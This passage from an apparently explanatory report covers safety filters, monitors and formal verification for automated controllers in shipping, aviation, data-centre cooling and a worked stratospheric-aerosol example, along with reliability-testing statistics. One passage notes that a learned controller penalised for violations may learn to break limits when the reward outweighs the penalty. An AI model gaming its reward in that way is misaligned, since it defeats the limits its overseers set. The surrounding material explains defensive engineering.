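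- The communication link should keep its capacity after any single failure.
- If an intruder compromises the centre, the ship should enter a fallback state or come under control from somewhere else.

A *fallback state* is the Code's version of a safe state. A ship enters this state when it leaves its *operational envelope*, the conditions in which it can operate safely, and remains in the fallback state until it can resume normal operation. Designers have to define these states in advance and show that they work. If the risk assessment shows a need, more than one independent fallback state should be available at any time.

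The Code sets goals and leaves most of the numbers to others. For example, it specifies "ample time" for a person to take over rather than a set number of seconds. Designers and the ship's national regulator must also decide which fallback state suits each place. Stopping may be safe in open water but dangerous in a narrow channel with a strong current.

### When many ships follow the same software

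Under the Code, each ship is certified separately, and a remote operations centre is certified separately for each ship it operates. Thirty ships could each have an acceptable fallback state, such as anchoring, and still block a channel if a failure at their shared centre made them all anchor at once. The Code partly addresses this problem by stating that an abnormal condition affecting several ships should trigger an alarm, and that regulators may need to review their approval when a centre takes on a second ship.

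Ships with full crews can also share a point of failure. Many get their position from the same satellite signals, and jamming can block those signals for every ship in the area. Ships also broadcast their positions by radio in a format that anyone with a transmitter can fake. Routing software that mistakes false positions for a traffic jam could divert ships from an open channel. In May 2026 the IMO adopted standards for a newer radio system that should be able to authenticate these messages.

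Sharing software can make errors happen together, even though it does not necessarily make them more common. Suppose each of 100 voyages has a 1% chance of a dangerous routing error. If the errors are independent, about one ship goes wrong on average, and the chance that ten or more do is below one in a million. If all 100 routes depend on one forecast, the average is the same, but there is a 1% chance that every ship goes wrong at once. Rescue services and ports can cope with one ship in trouble much more easily than with a hundred. Testing is also less informative, because 100 voyages that share a forecast are closer to one trial than to 100.

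#### Diverting a strait

Even a correct forecast can cause congestion if every ship responds to it in the same way. Suppose 30 ships a day use a strait, and the way around it passes through a canal that can handle 50 ships a day and already receives 40. The strait closes for five days and the software diverts every ship. The canal receives 70 ships a day, so its queue grows by 20 a day and reaches 100. Once the extra arrivals stop, the canal has spare capacity for only 10 ships a day, so the queue takes ten days to clear.

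A better plan would divert 10 ships a day, as many as the canal can absorb, and hold the other 20 in open water near the strait. If the strait can handle 50 ships a day when it reopens, it can clear 20 waiting ships a day on top of its normal 30.

| | Divert every ship | Divert 10 a day and hold 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest queue | 100 ships, at the canal | 100 ships, near the strait |
| Time to clear it | 10 days | 5 days |
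| Total waiting | 750 ship-days | 500 ship-days |

The longest queue is the same under either plan because the two passages together can take 20 fewer ships a day than need to pass. The software can only choose where the ships wait. Holding them near the strait spares them the detour and is better if the closure is short, but it would be a bad choice if the waiting area were under attack.

Software that plans each ship's route separately is likely to miss this. If the canal is three days' sailing away, live traffic data will show no extra queue for the first three days, and by then 90 diverted ships will be on their way. MacMartin and colleagues described the same delay problem for aerosol. Software that reacts only when the queue appears could send too many ships back towards the strait. To avoid this, the software can count the ships already heading for the canal when it calculates the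 next ship's route. It can then also tell ships to slow down. Fuel use per mile rises roughly with the square of speed, so a ship that slows from 14 to 12 knots burns about a quarter less fuel per mile and spends less time at anchor.

The limit of 10 diversions a day is too high because ships do not arrive evenly. A standard formula for random arrivals and handling times gives an average wait of about 2 hours when the canal receives 40 ships a day and nearly 12 hours when it receives 48. At 50 ships a day, the queue has no stable average and tends to keep growing. A flood barrier that closes to shipping for half a day causes a similar but smaller backlog when it reopens.

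### Rerouting aircraft to avoid contrails

Contrails are the lines of cloud that form behind aircraft when water vapour freezes around soot from the engines. In cold, humid air they can last for hours. At night they trap heat, but during the day they also reflect sunlight, so their net daytime effect may be neutral or even cooling. The research organisation Contrails.org attributes 1% to 2% of the Earth's warming to them, according to Fortune's *Google and the UK think changing flights paths could cut down on climate change* (2026). Ship exhaust also affects clouds, though cleaner fuel has weakened this effect. The best tests of rerouting for climate reasons come from aviation.

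In 2023 Google and American Airlines reported on 70 test flights over six months. Pilots used forecasts to avoid layers of air where contrails were likely, and satellite images showed 54% fewer contrails, according to GreenAir News. In *How AI is helping airlines mitigate the climate impact of contrails*, Google reports that the flights that tried to avoid contrails burned 2% more fuel. It estimates that the increase could be as low as 0.3% across an airline, because a small share of flights causes most of the warming. The method was impractical on a large scale because staff spent hours picking suitable flights by hand.

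#### The 2025 trial

Sankar and colleagues built contrail forecasts into American Airlines' ordinary planning software and tested them on flights from the United States to Europe, mostly at night, from January to May 2025. Every two or three weeks, they randomly assigned each pair of cities to a treatment or control group. They included only flights whose usual plan would cause contrail warming equivalent to at least 10 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

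For flights in the treatment group, the software produced a second plan that included contrail warming in its cost calculation at $50 a tonne. Suppose the usual plan would cause 40 tonnes' worth of warming and a slightly lower route would cause 10. Avoiding 30 tonnes is worth $1,500, so the software would choose the lower route if it added $600 in fuel and delay costs, but not if it added $2,000.

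A dispatcher, who plans the flight on the ground and shares responsibility for it with the pilots, could then choose either plan. Dispatchers released the contrail plan for 190 of the 1,232 flights in the treatment group, and 112 of those flights followed it.

| Group | Flights | Fewer observed contrails than control group |
|---|---|---|
| All treated flights | 1,232 | 11.6% |
| Dispatcher released the contrail plan | 190 | 29.5% |
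| Aircraft also flew it as planned | 112 | 62.0% |

The 11.6% figure is probably partly due to luck. If 190 flights cut their contrails by about 30% and the other 1,042 flew as usual, the reduction for the whole group would be about 5%, which is within the trial's margin of error of 2% to 20%.

The 62% figure compares the control group with flights that people chose to reroute, and those may have been easier cases. Storms, for example, keep dispatchers busy and may also affect contrails. When the researchers compared each of the 112 flights with the plan the software would otherwise have recommended, the forecast reduction was 49%. That comparison relies on the contrail forecast, which matched the satellite observations well on average. By either measure, the method works when aircraft follow it, at least for contrails large enough for a weather satellite to detect.

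Sankar and colleagues found no significant difference in fuel use. For the 112 flights, they estimated a 0.02% increase, with a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points, so an increase as large as the 2% reported in 2023 is unlikely. One probable reason is that the software weighed fuel against contrails and rejected detours that would burn too much fuel. *Towards climate compatible aviation*, however, reports that 25 TUIfly flights in a German trial used 2.8% more fuel and took an average of 1.7 minutes longer, for a simulated 70% reduction in the contrail effect.

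#### Why most flights kept their usual route

Dispatchers took part voluntarily and gave several reasons for rejecting contrail plans. Some plans required mid-flight climbs or descents, which are safe with air traffic control's agreement but which dispatchers and crews preferred to avoid. Others came close to the organised tracks over the Atlantic, where the software's usual planning aids did not work with contrail plans. Dispatchers also rejected plans because of turbulence, and used fewer contrail plans when they were busy.

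Dispatchers should reject a plan because of turbulence, but other problems came from the software's design. It showed contrail regions only from above, although aircraft avoided them mostly by changing altitude, so dispatchers could not easily tell the reason for an altitude change. In two or three cases, a dispatcher adjusted a contrail plan and unknowingly sent the aircraft through the region it was meant to avoid. Pilots received a note that the plan accounted for contrails, but no map of them, and about half of the released plans were not flown as intended.

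Cathay Pacific has since tried giving the forecasts directly to pilots through in-flight Wi-Fi. Google's *Our new contrail avoidance trial in Asia-Pacific* reports that the airline targeted more than 100 flights and that over 80 followed the avoidance routes. Google estimates that this reduced contrail warming by roughly 40%. The much higher take-up suggests that showing pilots the forecast helps, although the airline may also have picked flights that were easier to reroute.

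#### Is it worth the fuel?

Contrails disappear within hours, while carbon dioxide from extra fuel stays in the atmosphere for centuries. How much extra fuel is worth burning to avoid a contrail depends on the period of comparison, since contrails count for much more over 20 years than over 100. R&D World reports that David Lee, who led an influential assessment of aviation's climate effects, argues that the uncertainties and trade-offs are too large to treat contrail avoidance as an easy way to reduce warming. This objection is weaker for flights that use almost no extra fuel, as in the 2025 trial, than for large detours or daytime flights, where avoiding a contrail might cause slight warming.

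#### Moving traffic across a whole airspace

In a British trial called Operation Blue Skies, air traffic controllers will make the decision and tell selected aircraft over the eastern North Atlantic to climb or descend by up to 2,000 feet. The test periods are in the winters of 2026–27 and 2027–28. Pilots normally follow such instructions but, like a ship's master, can depart from them in an emergency. Fortune reports that around 10,000 flights are expected to cross the area during the tests and that controllers will change the altitude of 1% to 5% of them.

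The trial should provide evidence about crowding that the airline trials could not. Contrails.org acknowledges in *Operation Blue Skies* that the effect of rerouting many aircraft in the same airspace is still largely unexplored. Aircraft that leave a humid layer all need room at another altitude, and the tests will take place when traffic is light. If the shared forecast places the humid layer 2,000 feet too low, controllers could also move a whole group of aircraft into it. Satellites could reveal such a mistake within hours, and the contrails would soon disappear.

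## Limits that an automated order cannot exceed

An airline dispatcher can reject a bad contrail plan, and a ship's master can refuse a dangerous route. When orders take effect without approval, engineers can use a *safety filter* for part of this job. This is a separate, simpler component that checks each order and changes or blocks it if it would break a limit.

In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial for control engineers, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain that a filter is useful because it checks orders without regard to how the controller produced them. The controller can therefore be a neural network that nobody fully understands. Engineers verify the filter once and do not have to repeat the work when someone retrains the network. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the controller itself.

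### Kinds of filter

In the *Simplex architecture*, a monitor watches the system while a complex controller runs it. The monitor hands control to a simpler, well-tested fallback when the system nears a state from which the fallback could no longer keep it safe. Some versions return control to the complex controller as soon as the danger has passed, while others keep the fallback running until a set condition is met.

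The monitor has to act well before the system reaches a limit. A car travelling at 30 metres per second that can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs 75 metres to stop (30² ÷ 12). If it is 50 metres from a wall, braking can no longer prevent a collision. Control engineers therefore distinguish the allowed states, in which no limit is broken now, from the safe states, in which some available order can still prevent a violation later. A filter that checks only whether the current state is allowed would act too late to prevent the collision.

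*Shielding* filters out dangerous orders from a controller that learns by trial and error, so that the controller can experiment on real equipment without those orders taking effect. The usual alternative is to subtract points from the controller's reward for each violation, but the controller may then learn to break a limit when the reward for doing so outweighs the penalty. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, describes a cooling controller that first learned by imitation and then had its orders corrected before they took effect. This reduced overheating far more than penalties did and still saved substantial power. A controller trained behind a shield may never learn to avoid danger by itself, so the shield should normally stay in place after training.

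A third approach uses a *control barrier function*, a formula h that measures how much safety margin is left. It is positive inside the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The filter changes the controller's order only as much as necessary to stop h from shrinking too quickly, as *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains. Engineers have tried the method on both slow and fast machines, including an F-16 test jet in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026).

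### The barrier condition

For a system that receives orders at regular intervals, *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives the condition as

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(now)

Here γ is greater than 0 and at most 1. A single order may use up at most a fraction γ of the remaining margin. With γ = 0.1, it may use up a tenth of the margin, and with γ = 1, all of it.

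*Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) proves that the system never crosses the limit if every order meets this condition. After k orders, at least (1 − γ)^k of the original margin is left, and this fraction can become very small but never negative.

#### An aerosol programme with two limits

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose a government has decided that an aerosol programme must provide at least 0.8 and at most 1.0 W/m² of cooling. The cooling now stands at 0.9, the aerosol decays with a time constant of one year, and γ is 0.1. The filter works out which orders it can accept this month:

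1. With no new injection, the layer would keep e^(−1/12), or 92%, of its effect. Cooling would fall from 0.9 to 0.828 W/m².
2. The margin is 0.1 on each side. At least 90% of it must remain, which is 0.09, so next month's cooling has to lie between 0.89 and 0.91.
3. The month's injection must make up the difference. It has to add between 0.062 and 0.082 W/m².

If the controller orders 0.07, the filter passes the order unchanged. If it orders 0.12, the filter reduces the order to 0.082. A Simplex filter could instead discard the order of 0.12 and switch to a fixed fallback of 0.072 a month. In this simple model, that fallback brings the cooling back towards 0.9 from anywhere between the limits.

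An order to inject nothing also breaks the condition. It would leave cooling at 0.828, only 0.028 above the floor, and the filter requires a margin of 0.09. After a second month without injection, cooling would fall to 0.762, which is below the floor. The filter would therefore raise an order of zero to 0.062. An aerosol filter with a floor would need the authority to order an injection that the controller had not ordered, whereas in many machines the safe response is to block an order.

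The choice of γ determines how much warning people get. With γ = 1, the filter would let the controller skip this month, but it would then require at least 0.038 W/m² the next. With γ = 0.1, the cooling would take twelve months to fall to 0.828, the level that one skipped month would produce, even if the controller ordered the smallest permitted amount every month. A small γ gives people time to notice a bad trend, but it also slows changes they want.

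To hold the cooling at the floor of 0.8 W/m², the aircraft must be able to add at least 0.064 W/m² a month. If they could add only 0.05, cooling that started at 0.9 would fall below the floor in the sixth month, regardless of the filter. Like the car near the wall, this programme would be inside its limits at the start but not safe.

A monthly check also does not cover the days in between. If the cooling stood at 0.8 and the aircraft released the whole month's material on the last day, the cooling would fall to 0.736 before recovering. *Control Barrier Functions for Cyber-Physical Systems and Applications to NMPC* (2021) derives a stricter condition that covers the entire interval between orders. Spreading the flights over the month would mostly solve this problem. The delay while the droplets form is a harder problem, and a real filter would have to predict more than a month ahead to account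 for it.

### The limits that Stardust proposes

The most detailed public proposal for limits comes from Stardust, an Israeli company developing a system for stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI). In April 2026 its researchers published *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements* (Waxman, Spector and colleagues, 2026), which lists what any SAI system should be able to do. They argue that nobody can predict the regional effects of SAI well enough to limit them directly, so they put the strictest requirements on radiative forcing, which scientists can predict and measure better. The proposal's ozone limits are in Dobson units (DU), which measure the total ozone overhead, typically around 300 DU.

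| Quantity | Proposed requirement | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of adjustment | Significant changes in forcing within a month | The atmosphere's fastest responses take weeks |
| Local forcing | Predictable to within 10% | Today's greenhouse-gas forcing is also uncertain by about 10% |
| Average forcing in each hemisphere | Predictable and controllable to within 0.2 W/m² | An imbalance of 0.2 might move the tropical rain belt by about 0.2° of latitude |
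| Ozone between 60° South and 60° North | Changed by no more than 1 DU | Natural variation between years exceeds 3 DU |
| Ozone at higher latitudes in spring | Changed by no more than 3 DU | Natural variation is 20 to 30 DU |
| Temperature of the tropical lower stratosphere | Changed by no more than 1.5°C | Similar to the heating after the Pinatubo eruption |

"Local" here means averaged over one month and about 1,000 km, because winds mix the particles over roughly that distance in a month. Waxman and colleagues also want operators to be able to release particles separately in each 20-degree band of latitude.

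A filter depends heavily on the 10% requirement. In the example above, the injection had to add between 0.062 and 0.082 W/m². If its true effect could be 10% larger or smaller than predicted, only orders between about 0.069 and 0.074 W/m² would be certain to satisfy both limits. If the prediction could be off by more than about 14%, no order would be certain to satisfy both, and the engineers would have to choose a larger γ, ask for wider limits or improve the prediction. Even this calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the present cooling is known exactly. A 10% error in a measured 0.9 W/m² is 0.09 W/m², almost the whole margin on either side.

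Current instruments cannot check some of the requirements. Waxman and colleagues acknowledge that 1 DU is slightly below the smallest ozone trend that can now be measured and too small for current climate models to resolve. A filter could enforce such a limit only indirectly, for example by capping the mass of particles, and the cap would depend on laboratory chemistry. The proposal also calls for monitoring that can detect a change of 0.3 W/m² in the Earth's energy balance, but the satellite test described earlier needed a sudden change of about 0.7 W/m² for reliable detection within a year.

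Stardust has a commercial interest in these limits because it would have to build a system that meets them. The researchers favour purpose-made particles over sulfate, partly to reduce ozone loss and heating of the stratosphere, so strict limits on both would favour such particles. This does not make the limits wrong, and they are specific enough for other scientists to criticise. Waxman and colleagues also say that governments are responsible for setting requirements. But the proposal does not cover verification, including how confident anyone should be that a system meets each limit, and a filter built on these limits would need it.

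### Filters in data-centre cooling

Data centres provide some of the best-documented examples of a filter around a learned controller. In 2016 Google began using neural networks to recommend settings for the cooling equipment in its data centres. Staff decided whether to apply the recommendations, but found this too much work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the closed-loop operation that the company had adopted by 2018.

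Every five minutes, the system collected readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. It discarded settings whose effects it could not predict confidently, then checked the best remaining ones against limits the operators had written. The resulting orders went from Google's cloud to the data centre, where the local control system checked them against its own limits. If the AI system violated a limit, control passed smoothly to a neutral state, with conventional rules available as a backup. Operators could also take over at any time.

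Google deliberately kept the system within a narrow operating range at first, accepting smaller savings. It still reported savings of about 30% on average. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such figures are hard to compare between sites. They are also weak evidence of safety. Gamble and Gao do not report how often either check rejected an order, and those rejection rates would be more useful for judging the filter.

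*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a successor project that adapted the method to the cooling plants of a university campus and a large mixed-use building. For three months at each site, the project's controller alternated daily with the rule-based controller of Trane, a building-equipment company. The project's controller used 9% less energy than Trane's at one site and 13% less at the other.

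*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes control software that had to respect 59 limits on its orders and 24 on later sensor readings. Such software can guarantee a limit on an order, such as a maximum pump speed, by never sending a higher number, but it can only predict whether a future temperature will stay within its limit. Every five minutes, the software generated about 100,000 possible orders that met the 59 limits. Several neural networks then predicted the results of each order, and the software added a safety margin that grew with the disagreement between them. It discarded any order whose predicted result, with this margin, broke one of the other 24 limits, and usually chose the remaining order with the lowest predicted energy use. If no orders remained, the old control rules took over.

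The limits caused much of the trouble. A building manager could judge whether a situation was acceptable, but struggled to write formulas in advance that covered every unacceptable one. Some combinations of limits ruled out every possible order. Others were so tight that even the old rules, which had run the building for years, did not meet them. Luo and colleagues had to negotiate with Trane over which limits were necessary. A cooling plant is a small, familiar system with an expert on site, so writing limits for a regional power grid or the stratosphere is likely to be much harder.

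Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) reports that the company has extended a simulator-trained cooling controller to its air-cooled data centres, after a pilot cut supply-fan energy use by 20% and water use by 4%. The article describes how the simulator kept experiments away from live equipment, but not what checks the controller's orders now that it is running.

### Ground-collision avoidance in aircraft

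The filter with the most impressive record is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground. It works like a Simplex filter, except that it corrects a pilot instead of a complex controller.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes software that combines an aircraft's position and performance with a digital map of the terrain to predict whether the aircraft is about to crash. If so, the software rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It waits until the last moment because pilots need to fly low and would not tolerate a system that kept interfering. Air Combat Command, which is in charge of most US Air Force fighters, published a design rule that the system should activate only when required to prevent a ground collision.

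In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The student's F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the instructor, in another aircraft, radioed three times for the student to recover, and the cockpit sounded its own warnings, but the unconscious pilot could not respond. The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) then pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

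The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) entered service in 2014 and has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to a Lockheed Martin executive quoted in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The article reports that Israel will install the system on its own F-16s, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy is due to install it on two types of jet. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, and the US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these accidents.

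A count of saves leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent and any times it took over needlessly. But the saves are still strong evidence that the system works, since an unconscious pilot in a steep dive would very probably have died without it.

The problem suits a filter unusually well because mountains do not move, engineers know precisely how an F-16 flies, and the same manoeuvre works almost every time. Once the aircraft is climbing, the danger is over. An aerosol programme has no equivalent manoeuvre. If a volcanic eruption suddenly raised the cooling in the earlier example to 2.0 W/m², no order could remove the particles, and the cooling would stay above the 1.0 W/m² limit for about eight months even if injection stopped at once.

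The same laboratory has found it harder in practice to prevent collisions between aircraft. By 2017, its engineers had demonstrated a combined system for avoiding ground and mid-air collisions. AFRL later reported that the system was ready except for a suitable data link, which each aircraft needs to know where the others are. The algorithm worked, but like any such filter, it needs data on the hazards it is meant to avoid.

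### How filters fail

Hobbs and colleagues warn that a filter's guarantee no longer holds if the real system differs significantly from the model used to design the filter. In the aerosol example, suppose the particles cool 20% less than the filter assumes, and the controller always orders the smallest amount the filter permits. The cooling would fall below the 0.8 floor in the sixth month, even though the filter had approved every order.

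Luo and colleagues found an even worse error in their cooling model. They had trained it on records from the old rule-based controller, which often used the same settings for long periods. The model learned to predict temperatures and energy use from the state of the building, and its predictions often did not depend on the orders at all. It scored well on past data, but a filter that relied on it could hardly have distinguished a dangerous order from a harmless one. The researchers found the error by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the prediction changed as an engineer would expect. A climate model trained only on records of a world without SAI could have the same fault.

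A filter also offers little protection when it relies on the same false reading as the controller. Auto GCAS uses satellite positioning and a terrain map, so a position error could make a mountain appear to be somewhere else. Engineers can give the filter its own sensors, but this makes it more complex.

Even with a perfect model and perfect sensors, a filter enforces only the limits that somebody wrote down. A filter on global temperature would not have stopped the simulated programme described earlier, in which the Atlantic overturning circulation continued to weaken. Separate filters can also work against one another, as the overvoltage relays did in the Iberian blackout.

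Harm can build up from orders that are each permitted. Stardust's researchers estimate that an imbalance of 0.2 W/m² between the hemispheres would change a measure of monsoon rainfall by about 0.7%. If a filter used 0.2 W/m² as its limit, a programme could keep the imbalance at 0.15 W/m² every month for thirty years, reducing rainfall in the same places by perhaps 0.5%, and never trigger a correction. Limiting the running total as well would prevent this. Engineers can treat the total so far as another measured quantity and define h as the remaining allowance, and the barrier condition then works as before.

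Officials can also raise the limits gradually. Suppose they raise the permitted range of 0.8 to 1.0 W/m² by 0.05 every year to keep pace with rising greenhouse gases. Each change looks minor, and the filter would enforce each new range correctly. After twenty years the range would be 1.8 to 2.0 W/m², and stopping the programme would be far more dangerous than at the start. No check on individual orders can prevent this, so the people who approve each new range would have to consider how much harder the programme is becoming to stop.

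## Testing and proof before deployment

A safety filter limits the damage a bad controller can do, but someone still has to decide whether the controller and filter are good enough to switch on. Evidence for that decision can come from mathematical proof, a long run of trials without a failure, simulations, and small real-world trials.

### What a proof covers

Suppose an aerosol controller corrects the cooling once a year in proportion to the temperature error e, and the climate responds fully before the next decision. If each correction removes a fraction a of the error, then

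e(next) = (1 − a)·e(now)

With a = 0.8, an error of 0.1°C shrinks to 0.02°C after a year and 0.004°C after two. To prove that the error always shrinks, engineers look for a *Lyapunov function*, a formula V that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and smaller after every step. V = e² works because each step multiplies it by (1 − a)², which is less than 1 whenever a is between 0 and 2. This proof covers every possible error, which no number of trials could do.

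With a neural controller, the correction is the output of a network, and there is usually no such line of algebra. Checking a thousand temperatures is not enough either, because the network may behave badly somewhere between them. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, train a second neural network to serve as V and then check it everywhere:

1. They train a candidate V on a sample of states.
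2. A checking program divides the whole range of states into regions small enough that V is a flat slope inside each one.
3. In every region, the program checks that V is positive and falling, using the machine's exact equations of motion.
4. If the program finds a state where V fails, that state joins the training data and the process starts again. If it finds none, the proof is complete.

The largest neural controller that Yarbrough and colleagues verified this way has four layers of 64 neurons and moves a robot arm with two joints. Four numbers describe the arm's state, and the proof covers joint angles up to 22.5 degrees from the target. Finding and checking the proof took about 53 minutes. On the same problem, two other tools reached the one-hour time limit and a third stopped with an error. Yarbrough and colleagues also handled an epidemic model with ten state variables, but that model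 had no neural controller.

The main obstacle to proof is the number of state variables. *Hyperlyve* includes a proof that the time needed can grow exponentially in the worst case, and *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same problem for a different method. A climate model tracks temperature, wind and humidity in thousands of grid cells. For systems made of many similar parts, *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, 2026) proposes certifying a part together with its neighbours and reusing the result wherever the same structure recurs. This might suit a power grid, but it would be harder to apply to the atmosphere, which is not made of repeating parts.

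Verification tools can accept much larger networks when the question is narrower. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), lists problems ranging from control certificates with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters to an image classifier with 138 million. These are the sizes of the problems the organisers set, and a tool can run out of time on any of them. For the image classifier, the tools check whether small changes to the pixels of a particular picture can change the label. In another set of problems, a network predicts how generators in a power grid should share the load, and the tools check whether its answer could overload a line when demand differs slightly from a known case.

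These questions concern a single output from the network, but a controller's safety depends on thousands of successive commands. Tools that follow a controller and its surroundings through time can cover only a limited number of steps because their approximation errors build up, as *Vancomycert* (2026) explains. A Lyapunov function avoids this limit, but people can find one only for small systems.

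### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards guaranteed safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending this kind of proof to powerful AI systems. Their scheme needs a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, and a *specification*, which defines the acceptable effects. A *verifier* must then prove that the system meets the specification in the world model, or put an upper limit on the probability that it does not. For the aerosol order, the world model would be a climate model that includes its uncertainties, and the specification might cap the probability of weakening a monsoon. The verifier would check the month's injection before any aircraft took off.

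The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to a programme based on this idea. The original plan included demonstrations on physical systems, with energy grid balancing among the possible uses. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the agency has cancelled the second round of funding for these applications and made cybersecurity the main focus. ARIA also dropped a plan to develop specialised AI for the programme and moved that plan's £18 million to proof tools. The reason, according to an interview published by ARIA (2025), is that the programme's leaders expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon anyway.

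ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that production-grade software and hardware are secure. A project on pharmaceutical supply chains has also continued. Its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of supply processes, and is now working with companies to build and test AI tools. ARIA does not report any verified controller in use on a power grid or other infrastructure.

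In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann acknowledges that it may be infeasible to prove directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. The alternative is to use learned certificates, like the V in *Hyperlyve*, which are hard to find but much easier to check. An AI can search for a certificate and a small, trusted program can check it, so nobody has to trust the AI. For closed-loop systems, Ammann envisages certifying a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller together, which is the Simplex arrangement described earlier.

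#### A proof about a model

The main objection is that a proof about a model is not a proof about the world. In the example above, a controller with a = 1.6 passes, because (1 − 1.6)² is 0.36 and V shrinks at every step. But suppose each correction actually takes an extra year to work, so that this year's change in temperature depends on last year's error:

e(next) = e(now) − a·e(last year)

This loop is stable only if a is less than 1. With a = 1.6, an error that has been 0.1°C for two years becomes −0.06, −0.22, −0.12 and 0.23°C over the next four years, and the swings keep growing. The algebra in the original proof was correct, but its model of the climate left out the delay.

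A proof can cover a range of models. If the aerosol might be anywhere from half to twice as effective as expected, and the delay might or might not exist, the designer can set *a* below 0.5 so that it stays under 1 even if it doubles. The proof then holds in all these cases, though the controller is slower. This works well for uncertainties that somebody has thought to include, but it would not have helped with the overvoltage cascade in Spain, which the designers of load shedding had not planned for.

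Ammann accepts much of this. As AI takes over proving, trust increasingly depends on the specification and the assumptions, so people have to audit those carefully. For scientific models, including climate models, the thesis suggests checking for consistency instead of correctness. That would catch contradictions between parts of a model, but a consistent model can still make wrong predictions, for example about the monsoon.

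Proof has its best record in software, where the mathematical description can be very close to the real system. Ammann cites a US defence research programme, HACMS, in which formally verified components on real machines, including a crewed helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers. A small gap remains even in software, because many proofs about neural networks assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their numbers. Rounding can change a result that is very close to a limit, so Ladner and colleagues had to hold the software version fixed for their competition. They also deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award only 10 for a right one, which is sensible because a faulty verifier could certify a dangerous controller.

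### How many trials are enough?

Testers can also simply run the system and count failures. Suppose each order fails with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of n orders without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need so many trials that a system with a failure rate of p would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

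(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. The number of trials is therefore about 3/p, the rule of thumb used earlier. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 orders without a failure.

| System | Orders | Time to reach 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Aerosol programme | One a month | 2,500 years |
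| Maeslant barrier | About 1.1 closures a year, including tests | 27,000 years |
| Ship routing | 100 a day | 300 days |
| Data-centre cooling | One every five minutes | 104 days |

A single failure during testing raises the requirement to about 47,000 orders. Strictly speaking, any change to the software resets the count to zero, because the new version is a different system.

Routine orders still provide less evidence than their number suggests. For example, 30,000 cooling orders from a mild spring provide little evidence about how the system would perform in a heatwave. The calculation also depends on somebody noticing a failure, but the regional effects of aerosol could take a decade or more to detect.

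#### The argument about ultra-reliable software

Butler and Finelli made the classic case against relying on such tests in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). The usual target for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule above, showing this would take 3 billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years. A thousand computers running in parallel would still need more than three centuries. Engineers had hoped to avoid this problem by having separate teams write several versions of a program, since three versions that fail independently will very rarely fail together. But separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and proving that their versions fail independently would also require an impossible amount of testing.

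Littlewood and Strigini concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that someone who knows nothing about a system except that it has run for ten years without failing should give it only about an even chance of running another ten without failing.

The reply is that engineers rarely know nothing. They have design reviews, proofs of some components and experience with similar systems, and they can combine this evidence with testing. Strigini and Povyakalo worked out a cautious way to do so in *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (2013). Suppose earlier evidence justifies a probability θ that the controller is free of a certain kind of fault. To be pessimistic, suppose also that if the fault exists, it causes failures at a rate of just p, which makes it as hard as possible to catch among the rates that matter. After n orders without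 a failure, the probability that the fault is absent has risen to

θ ÷ [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

If the initial probability that the system is fault-free (θ) is 90%, and a faulty system would fail on 1 in 10,000 orders (p), it takes about 7,500 orders without a failure to raise that probability to 95%. This is a quarter of the original number. A cooling controller could issue that many orders in 26 days. An aerosol programme would still need over 600 years, and ten years without a failure would raise the probability only from 90% to 90.1%. If θ is 50%, the requirement rises to more than 29,000 orders, close to the original number.

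The reply is correct, but it is much more useful for cooling plants than for the stratosphere. For the stratosphere, nearly all the confidence would have to come from whatever justified the initial 90%. With a learned climate controller, that would mostly be expert judgement about simulations.

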